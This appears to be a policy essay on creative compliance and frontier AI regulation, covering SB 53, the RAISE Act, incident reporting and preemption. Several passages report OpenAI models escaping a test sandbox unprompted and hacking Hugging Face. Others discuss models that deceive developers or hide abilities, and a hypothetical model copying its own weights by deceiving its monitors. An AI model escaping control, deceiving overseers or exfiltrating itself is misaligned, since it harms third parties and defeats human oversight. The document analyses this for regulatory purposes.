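Making a rule more precise doesn't necessarily stop firms from escaping it. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes "creative compliance", in which a company obeys the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The paper draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators about tax avoidance, and on McBarnet's research with Christopher Whelan about creative accounting.

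British employers had to pay national insurance, a payroll tax, on salaries but not on shares. Some financial firms therefore paid large bonuses in shares, which staff could immediately sell. The government extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to paying bonuses in fine wine, which was easy to sell but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

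Companies used the same approach to hide debts. A British company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. The law counted another company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its share capital or controlled who sat on its board. So a company would own exactly half of another company's shares, have its bank own the other half, appoint half the directors, and give those directors two votes each. This gave it complete control of the other company while keeping that company's debts out of its own accounts.

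In 1989 Parliament adopted a much broader definition, based on whether one company actually exercised control over another. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned equally by two partners and claiming that neither was in control.

Accounting regulators also took nine years and four drafts to introduce a general principle that companies must report the substance of their transactions as well as the legal form. McBarnet found that the enforcement panel had used the principle only once, against a small company. Regulators were afraid that losing in court could encourage many more companies to try the same thing. Companies also asked for examples of how the principle applied, and some then treated the examples as new rules to avoid.

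Vague principles may still deter some companies. McBarnet suggests that a company may be more cautious when it can't tell what the regulator will act against, much as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts. But if the regulator never uses its powers, companies may eventually stop worrying about them.

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue and later fine-tuning, so a developer can't escape it just by moving sales into a sister company or splitting one training run into two. A company could still plan a model that stays just below the computing threshold. The European AI Office could cover such a model anyway, though the British experience suggests that regulators may hesitate to use such broad powers.

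Loopholes do damage only if companies look for them. McBarnet argues that creative compliance requires a company to see the law as raw material for its lawyers to work on. Two developers could therefore respond very differently to the same wording.

### Power plants that judged their own repairs

New Source Review, a permit scheme under the US Clean Air Act, combined a vague exemption with self-classification. Since 1977, anyone building a fossil-fuel power plant has needed a permit that requires pollution controls. Congress let existing plants wait until they made a "major modification", meaning a change that would significantly increase their emissions. "Routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" was exempt.

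The plant's owner decided whether its work was routine, and a lot of money could depend on that decision. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012) put the cost of one common type of control at $108 million to $129 million for a typical coal-fired generating unit, and a single plant can have several units.

The test for whether work was routine weighed the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. Courts disagreed about whether to compare the work with normal practice in the industry or with the history of that unit. An owner that expected to increase emissions could also avoid a permit by subtracting reductions it had made in the previous five years.

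Owners generally didn't have to tell the authorities when they used these exemptions. Some state officials told GAO that owners regularly asked for advice, but others said such requests were uncommon. Many owners may have hesitated to ask because the regulator might disagree and require expensive controls. In 2007 the EPA also decided that owners who concluded they needed no permit had to keep records only if they saw a reasonable possibility that emissions would increase significantly. Owners who were confident that there would be no such increase could therefore avoid keeping the records an inspector would need to check that judgment.

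Routine inspections rarely caught violations, because inspectors checked whether plants followed their existing permits, not whether they should have applied for new ones. From the mid-1990s, the EPA examined plants' old construction and emissions records instead. By 2012 it had investigated 831 generating units and alleged violations at 467 of them, or 56%.

These were allegations, and federal courts sometimes disagreed with the EPA. The agency also focused on large coal-fired units, so the 56% doesn't describe power plants in general. But the investigations covered a number of units equal to about 81% of the coal-fired units operating in 2010. Even if all the others had complied, the EPA would have alleged violations at about 45% of coal-fired units.

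The figures don't show how many owners knew they needed a permit. An EPA official and an industry representative told GAO that owners of smaller units might lack the expertise to apply the rules. This explanation is less convincing for American Electric Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, two very large power companies that accounted for 105 of the 263 units covered by settlements. They could afford expert advice, though their experts may honestly have disagreed with the EPA about what "routine" meant.

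An owner could gain a lot by choosing the convenient reading, even if the EPA eventually objected. Settlements took seven years on average. They required about $12.8 billion of pollution controls, but the civil penalties were only about $80 million, or roughly $300,000 per unit. Owners would probably have had to install similar controls if they had applied for permits, so those who were caught had often mainly delayed the expense.

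The vague rules also seem to have made some owners too cautious. Industry representatives told GAO that uncertainty could discourage owners from making their plants more efficient, because the work might require a permit. They had an interest in saying so, but Calfee and Craswell's model also predicts this result.

The EPA tried to clarify the exemption in 2003 by automatically treating replacements as routine if they met conditions such as a cost limit. A federal appeals court struck down the change in 2006 because it contradicted the Clean Air Act. So regulators can't always fix a vague rule by issuing a more precise one, especially if the vagueness comes from the statute.

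A frontier developer makes a similar judgment when it decides whether an updated model needs a new transparency report. A report costs far less than pollution controls, so developers have less reason to avoid it. But the tests behind the report could delay a release, and a company racing its competitors might care more about a few weeks' delay than about the cost of the tests.

### Employers who decided that a hiring law did not apply

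New York City's Local Law 144 offers more direct evidence about AI rules. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software but have different legal duties, depending on how they say they make decisions. An employer that ranks candidates by an AI score can argue that its managers give more weight to interviews.

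For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for the documents that a job applicant should be able to find. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They identified 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices for applicants, including 11 with both.

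The other 373 employers without an audit did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tools, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

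Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't work out what share break the law because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, so the law at least changed what that company did.

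Employers had a strong reason to prefer the narrow reading. An audit that revealed racial or sexual bias could help someone sue them for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

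That suggests some employers knowingly broke the law, although nobody can tell how many. Clearer definitions might therefore not be enough, because an employer that already knows the law applies may still prefer to publish nothing.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

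Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that those companies came from lists of employers that had already published bias audits. So even employers that accepted that the law applied to them may often have broken it, and the review didn't cover the much larger group that had published nothing. The city told the state auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied mainly on complaints, and job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool the employer never mentioned.

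The city agreed to review audits more carefully, but it declined to create a process for finding possible violations that nobody had complained about. Its improvements may therefore mostly affect employers that publish audits. An employer that wants to avoid attention could decide it is safer to say the law doesn't apply to it.

Large AI developers can't easily claim that a whole law doesn't apply to them. It is well known that OpenAI and Google train very large models and earn far more than $500 million a year. They have more freedom to decide whether a particular safeguard, model update or incident falls under a rule, and OpenAI's decisions of this kind in 2026 led to two public disputes.

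### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The safety report published with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the first OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level might help someone cause serious damage through hacking.

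The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. It argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions. California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so this was potentially the law's first big test.

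OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify it. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

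OpenAI's reading is defensible. A model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own, so a company could reasonably reserve its safeguards against rogue behaviour for models that can do both. OpenAI also published its interpretation with the model, so critics could challenge it.

But the clarification came with the release, when OpenAI had the most to gain from a narrow reading. The Midas Project argued that if the framework was unclear, the company should have fixed it beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

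The critics also doubted that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about two of GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities differently. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, but it relied on indirect evidence to conclude that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary. The evidence on autonomy may have been stronger, so the difference doesn't prove bad faith. It does show how much a developer can influence its own duties by deciding whether safeguards apply when the evidence is inconclusive.

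California requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. A developer may be able to change its duties in practice without doing so if it says it has only explained what its framework always meant. A court could reject that explanation, but someone would have to bring a case first. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

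Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that in July experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the requirement for misalignment safeguards, this time because of what its models had done to another company.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had, without being told to, escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

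KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the escape because California requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

Neither reason is quite right. METR's summary of the law lists four categories of "critical safety incident", and three do fit KQED's description: deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, deaths or injuries after someone gains unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. KQED's account mentions no deaths or injuries and no damage near the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

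KQED left out the fourth category, a model deceiving its own developer, which requires no injury or damage. This category has a fairly narrow exception for tests, which covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deceptive subversion of the developer's controls.

OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. On a narrow reading, the exception doesn't apply, because a test of hacking is not a test of whether models will deceive OpenAI and escape. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to break into computer systems, and that breaking out of the test environment was a form of the behaviour it wanted to elicit. The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

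Even without the exception, the incident may not qualify. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but KQED's account doesn't establish that they did so by deceiving the company. A model that finds a weakness in a security system hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If the models disguised their activity to evade OpenAI's monitoring, the case for reporting would be much stronger.

The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is easier to dispute. Models that attack a real company without being told to seem to show the combination of hacking and loss of control that the law is meant to address. But OpenAI could argue that the incident only confirmed a risk it already knew about, or that the attack was far too small to suggest a catastrophe.

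KQED may therefore be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the law is less clear on this than KQED suggested. The answer depends on facts that OpenAI knows best and on legal terms that it interprets first. If OpenAI decided that the incident fell outside the law, it didn't have to explain that decision to the public.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI may have filed a report with the state even if it thought it didn't have to. A developer less confident in its public image, or one whose models attacked a company that never noticed, might have said nothing.

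When KQED published its report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their controls. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, or they may have had some and either told the state privately or decided that the law didn't require a report. As with the employers in New York, the public can't tell which is true.

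## What happens when several jurisdictions regulate the same conduct

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that offers its models in Europe and across the United States will answer to the European AI Office and to authorities in California, New York and Illinois for much of the same conduct. Differences in those authorities' definitions, deadlines or forms, known as fragmentation, can make a company repeat work, give it duties that don't match, or leave the outcome to whichever authority enforces least. But overlap also lets one state try a rule before others copy it, and lets one authority act when another doesn't.

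### Doing the same work several times

Until 2018, an American state could make a retailer collect its sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and states soon extended the duty to online sellers based elsewhere. A small company that sells scarves across the country may now have to know, for each state, how much it can sell before the duty applies, whether scarves are taxable, and at what rate. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office found that sellers were paying for software, advice and audits to keep up with many different systems. It suggested that Congress consider nationwide limits on what states can require of remote sellers.

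Frontier developers face much less repetition, because legislators largely copied the three state laws from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York actually requires more detail, though a developer can write one framework that meets New York's standard and publish it once.

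Some duplication remains. A large developer must send summaries of the risk from internal use to three state offices. New York also requires a disclosure statement every two years and Illinois requires one every year, and both charge developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. These duties are a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but they give it little reason to break the law. The Illinois audit may cost a good deal more, but it isn't duplication because no other state requires one.

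Inconsistent rules may harm companies more than duplicate ones. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) used the US government's daily record of rules to measure how far several federal agencies oversee the same subjects. Companies more exposed to this overlap had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Redundant rules explained part of the effect, but inconsistencies between agencies explained more. The study measured cost rather than compliance, and it looked at federal agencies rather than states. It still suggests that the number of AI laws is a poor measure of their burden, since three identical laws could be easier to comply with than two that define the same incident differently.

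### When the duties do not match

Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, have to register in California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon. In 2025 two privacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the four registers and found many companies that had registered in one state but not in another. Some had probably broken the law, but others may have done no business in the second state or fallen outside its definition of a data broker.

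Differences between the states' data broker registers made it harder to tell who was complying, but having several registers also helped. A company that has registered as a data broker in Vermont will find it awkward to explain to Texas regulators why it isn't one. New York City's hiring law had no comparable register, so when an employer posted no bias audit, researchers couldn't tell whether the law covered it.

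Outsiders can't make the same comparison for AI incidents, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Authorities could make it if they shared reports. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which seems to include other states. California's narrower list covers the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". New York could therefore alert California to an incident that the developer had decided not to report there, but it is less clear that California could do the same for New York.

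### Reporting a theft of model weights in 2027

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that hackers have copied the weights of its best model, which it sells in Europe and the United States. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer doesn't know who the hackers are.

In Europe, the developer must report the theft if it follows the Code of Practice. The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which METR says developers must report within five days. If the five days run from the discovery, the first report is due to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities by Saturday 6 March. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the Future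 of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action.

The developer would not have to report the theft to any American state under that state's frontier AI law. California's definition of a critical safety incident, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates the governor's signature.

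A theft by human hackers that has hurt nobody doesn't fit any of the other categories of incident. If the model had instead copied its own weights out of the company by deceiving the staff who monitor it, the company might have to report the incident to the states even though nobody was hurt.

Each state also requires a much faster warning, within 24 hours, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has injured somebody, so a developer that learns the thieves are preparing an attack has no duty to give the 24-hour warning before then. Other laws might still require disclosure, for example if the hackers also took personal data, and most companies would presumably call the police.

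Suppose the developer then learns, on Monday 12 April, that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient was badly hurt as a result. The theft now seems to qualify in all three states.

| Who receives the report | Theft, nobody hurt | After an injury |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | First report by 6 March, then regular updates | Has known for more than five weeks; serious harm to health has its own 15-day limit |
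| New York, Department of Financial Services | Nothing due | By 15 April (72 hours) |
| Illinois, emergency management agency and attorney general | Nothing due | By 15 April (72 hours) |
| California, Office of Emergency Services | Nothing due | By 27 April (15 days) |

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer could also dispute whether the theft "resulted in" the injury, since a criminal made a separate decision to attack the hospital.

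The three deadlines are the most visible difference between the regimes but probably the least important, because a company can meet all of them by meeting the shortest. It can write one report within 72 hours and send it to every regulator. All three states let it amend the report later, and their good-faith exceptions should cover reasonable mistakes in the first version.

The difference in definitions matters more because it determines whether a developer files a report at all. From March until the attack in April, European officials would know that criminals had a dangerous model, while officials in the three states might not. The state laws agree on this point, so people campaigning against the American "patchwork" would not find the gap.

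New York lost early warning of model weight thefts partly because it harmonised its AI safety law with California's. Its original law required developers to report incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The National Law Review lists the theft of model weights among these incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine report that Governor Hochul complained the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, and the compromise adopted much of California's wording. New York kept its 72-hour deadline but accepted California's condition that an incident must have caused injury. Developers now have a single definition to follow, but they no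 longer have to report a theft of model weights unless it causes injury.

### How much depends on who enforces

Two authorities can apply the same rule to the same company and reach different results. In the US, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that both gave the same banks. Federal examiners were consistently harsher, and state examiners tended to reverse some of the federal downgrades. Since the schedule decided whose turn it was, the difference can't be explained by federal examiners getting worse banks.

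Harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but the study also found that banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the leniency did harm.

Investment advisers provide a second test. After the financial crisis, Congress moved many medium-sized advisers from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to state regulators. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), found that client complaints against those advisers then rose relative to complaints against advisers that stayed under federal supervision. Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, but the rise strongly suggests that the change of supervisor made a difference.

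Both studies support federal enforcement, and supporters of state AI laws should take them seriously. State officials may be more lenient because they worry more about a big local employer, or because they have less expertise. But the studies compare state supervisors with established federal ones. Frontier AI has no federal regulator with a comparable statute, so ending state enforcement today would not transfer the work to a stricter regulator.

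A company can exploit these differences only if it has some influence over who supervises it. An American bank can change its supervisor by switching between a state and a national charter. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that handles data in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main European base. For several of the largest American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to Irish decisions, but they usually have to wait for a draft, and major cases have taken years.

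The EU responded in 2025 with a regulation that sets deadlines and common procedures for cross-border cases. That should reduce delay, but the lead authority keeps its central role. Having a single lead authority spares companies from answering the same questions in many countries, but it also makes everyone depend on how quickly and firmly that authority acts.

The AI Act avoids much of this problem by having the AI Office supervise the most capable general-purpose models. American frontier developers can't easily choose a lenient state either. New York's law applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so OpenAI would have to stop offering its models to New Yorkers to escape it, and moving its offices to Texas would not be enough.

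### What a second authority adds

In US pollution law, overlap can compensate for a weak enforcer. States do most of the day-to-day enforcement of federal air and water rules, but they do it unevenly. One sign of this is the missing and unreliable discharge data that GAO found in some states. The EPA can bring its own case when a state does too little, so a polluter on good terms with state officials still risks federal enforcement.

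The state AI laws will soon work in a similar way, although none of the authorities is senior to the others. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose when only California could fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek a penalty for the same kind of breach, whatever California decides. Illinois will follow a year later. A developer that expects to escape a penalty because the attorney general is too busy or too friendly to act will then need that to be true in all three states.

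A second authority helps less if it relies on the same information as the first. California and New York could both overlook a broken promise that only the developer's staff know about. Illinois may help them because it will require each large developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its yearly audit. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois could find the evidence California needs for a case, since the developer will probably use one framework everywhere.

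The same overlap makes it harder to learn from differences between state laws. CSIS argues that state experiments should inform federal law, and the outside audit is an obvious example, because California and New York dropped the requirement and Illinois kept it. But any large developer that operates in Illinois will need an audit, and that probably means nearly all of them, so there will be few unaudited developers to compare them with. Researchers will be able to see whether audits are practical and what they uncover, but they will struggle to show how developers would have behaved without them.

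### Accepting another authority's rules

Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts compliance with the other's rule as compliance with its own, so a company can follow one set of requirements while both authorities remain in place. The state AI laws have a one-way version for incident reports, in which the state accepts compliance with a federal rule.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead. California treats a developer that does so as having complied with the state's reporting section, as long as it meets the federal standard; failing to meet it violates California law.

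This last provision saves paperwork, but it also lets California enforce federal standards. Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but a developer that chose to rely on designated guidance would face a state penalty for ignoring it. California could also act when a developer broke a federal rule and federal officials did not respond.

California might have trouble noticing the violation, though, because the federal rule doesn't require developers to send their reports to the state. New York's law requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. This takes almost no extra work and keeps a second authority informed, so New York's version seems clearly better.

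The engrossed Illinois bill sets a stricter condition for recognising a federal rule, which must also require independent audits comparable to the state's own. In return, a developer that met such a rule would satisfy the whole Illinois act, not just its reporting section. Under the bill, the agency "shall" designate suitable federal rules, whereas designation is optional in California and New York.

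None of these clauses covers reports to another state or to the EU. In the stolen-weights example, a developer that sent the AI Office a thorough report in March would still have to file separately with all three states in April. California could reasonably refuse to treat a report to the AI Office as a complete substitute for its own, because it can't control what the AI Office shares with it. But it could let the developer submit a copy of that report in place of California's form, as long as the developer added anything missing.

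The EU is trying something like this for software security. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents through a single platform that reaches both a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. An early warning is due within 24 hours, and a fuller notification of an exploited vulnerability within 72 hours. A shared platform saves companies from filing twice, even where authorities refuse to recognise each other's rules, but it can't fix a mismatch in definitions, because a company that believes an event isn't reportable won't file at all.

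Recognizing another jurisdiction's rules also depends on a sound test of whether those rules are equivalent. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), had no such test. The state's rules would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, so a weak federal rule could have displaced a stronger state rule on the same subject.

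### Whether Congress should displace the state laws

Preemption means that a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could forbid states to regulate the subject at all, even if the federal rule is weak. Illinois has taken the second approach by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The Trump administration has pressed for federal preemption of state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws that year but dropped it. In December 2025 a presidential order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace state AI laws. In June a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte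 and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Supporters of preemption often complain about duplicate paperwork, but this is one of their weaker arguments while the three laws are so alike. A better argument is that state laws could diverge. New York's new office can write further rules, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own bills. Even if each state makes only small, sensible changes, developers could face several definitions of a substantially modified model within a few years.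 Kalmenovitz and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of inconsistency is particularly expensive.

Federal law could also do more to reduce the risk itself. A stolen model can do harm anywhere in the country, and the federal government has intelligence agencies that Illinois lacks. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, counted the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have had to report such incidents within 72 hours. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the reports. In the example above, American officials would have learned of the theft by 4 March, before the AI Office's deadline.

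That supports passing a good federal law, but it doesn't show that Congress must preempt the state laws. Congress could require earlier and broader reports and leave the state rules in place, and the recognition clauses would then let developers use the federal report in California and New York. Preemption is necessary only if the state duties interfere with the federal ones, or if their extra cost outweighs their added benefit.

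One argument for keeping the state laws is that federal law is hard to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that copying SB 53 into federal law would be inadequate because the California law has no system for verifying compliance and sets no minimum standard for what developers promise. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can correct such weaknesses fairly quickly. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree it needs changing. If Congress adopted weak rules and barred the states from adding to them, the weaknesses could remain for a long time.

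The group's argument is weaker against a federal law that gives an agency power to update the rules. The group asks for such a law, and the FRONTIER Act would have met part of that request. But the July text let the agency raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending without giving it the same power to lower them. If smaller companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply, the agency would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds.

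A badly drafted preemption clause could also add to the complexity it was meant to remove. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten. If a clause displaced state laws on "frontier model safety", for instance, courts would have to decide whether that phrase covered whistleblower protection or a ban on misleading statements. Until they did, developers would have to guess which duties they still had, and might choose an interpretation that gave them fewer.

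By December the debate in Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals and finds that none would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

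A federal law that left the state laws in place would be politically easier but would add another layer of rules. PYMNTS reports that another bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain incidents. The July FRONTIER text defined a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would have been large under that definition but not under the state laws.

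According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. If the two audits overlap heavily, a developer may pay twice for similar work. Illinois could avoid that by recognising the federal audit, provided that the federal audit is at least as demanding as its own and that the signed act kept the recognition clause.

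On present evidence, the three state laws are too similar for consistency to justify preempting them, and no federal law exists yet to replace them. The case for preemption would be much stronger if the states' definitions diverged and Congress had already created a capable regulator. Until then, a federal minimum with a broad definition of incidents would close the gap in coverage of stolen model weights, and recognition clauses like New York's would prevent most of the extra paperwork.

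## When rules produce documents and leave conduct unchanged

Any authority that supervises a frontier developer will learn about the company mainly from what the company writes. A published framework is much easier to check than the tests it describes, so a company with limited time for compliance will tend to spend it on the document, even if nobody there intends to deceive.

Disclosure can still change a developer's conduct if readers act on it. Customers may leave, or a prosecutor may sue over a broken promise. But readers can do little if they can't tell whether a document is true.

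Privacy law offers the best evidence on this problem because researchers can use software to compare what thousands of websites disclose to visitors with how those sites track them. No one outside a frontier AI developer can observe its conduct that closely.

### More disclosure without more clarity

The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, requires companies to tell people in clear language how they use personal data. A regulator can easily check whether a privacy policy covers a required topic, but would struggle to prove that the policy is unclear. In *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato studied a large sample of German firms' policies and found that after the GDPR the firms disclosed more, but their policies became no easier to read.

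Germany has several regional data protection authorities, some better funded than others. Firms under the better-funded authorities wrote more readable privacy policies but didn't disclose more. This would make sense if most firms met the easily checked disclosure requirement anyway and met the vaguer readability requirement only under pressure, though richer regions may also differ in other ways.

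Cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask permission to track a visitor, have the same problem. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and examined 680 that used one of five common consent tools. Where a notice listed the companies that might receive a visitor's data, the median list had 315 names. The descriptions of those companies averaged almost 8,000 words, or about half an hour of reading.

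Nouwens and colleagues applied three tests drawn from European law. A visitor had to consent by a clear action such as clicking a button, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and the site couldn't tick optional boxes in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three. Actual compliance was probably lower, since the law also has requirements that the software couldn't test.

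Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the same supplier's tool, Quantcast. Many site owners had probably bought a tool and assumed it made them compliant. But some had a reason to prefer a bad design, since removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points in an experiment with 40 people.

### Websites that ask for consent and ignore the answer

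A website can have a proper cookie notice and still track people who refuse. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, tested this on a list of 97,090 websites popular in Europe. They trained software to find each cookie notice, click its buttons and record which cookies the site then set. The software found a reject button on 16,231 sites, and 65.4% of those sites still set advertising or analytics cookies after it clicked the button.

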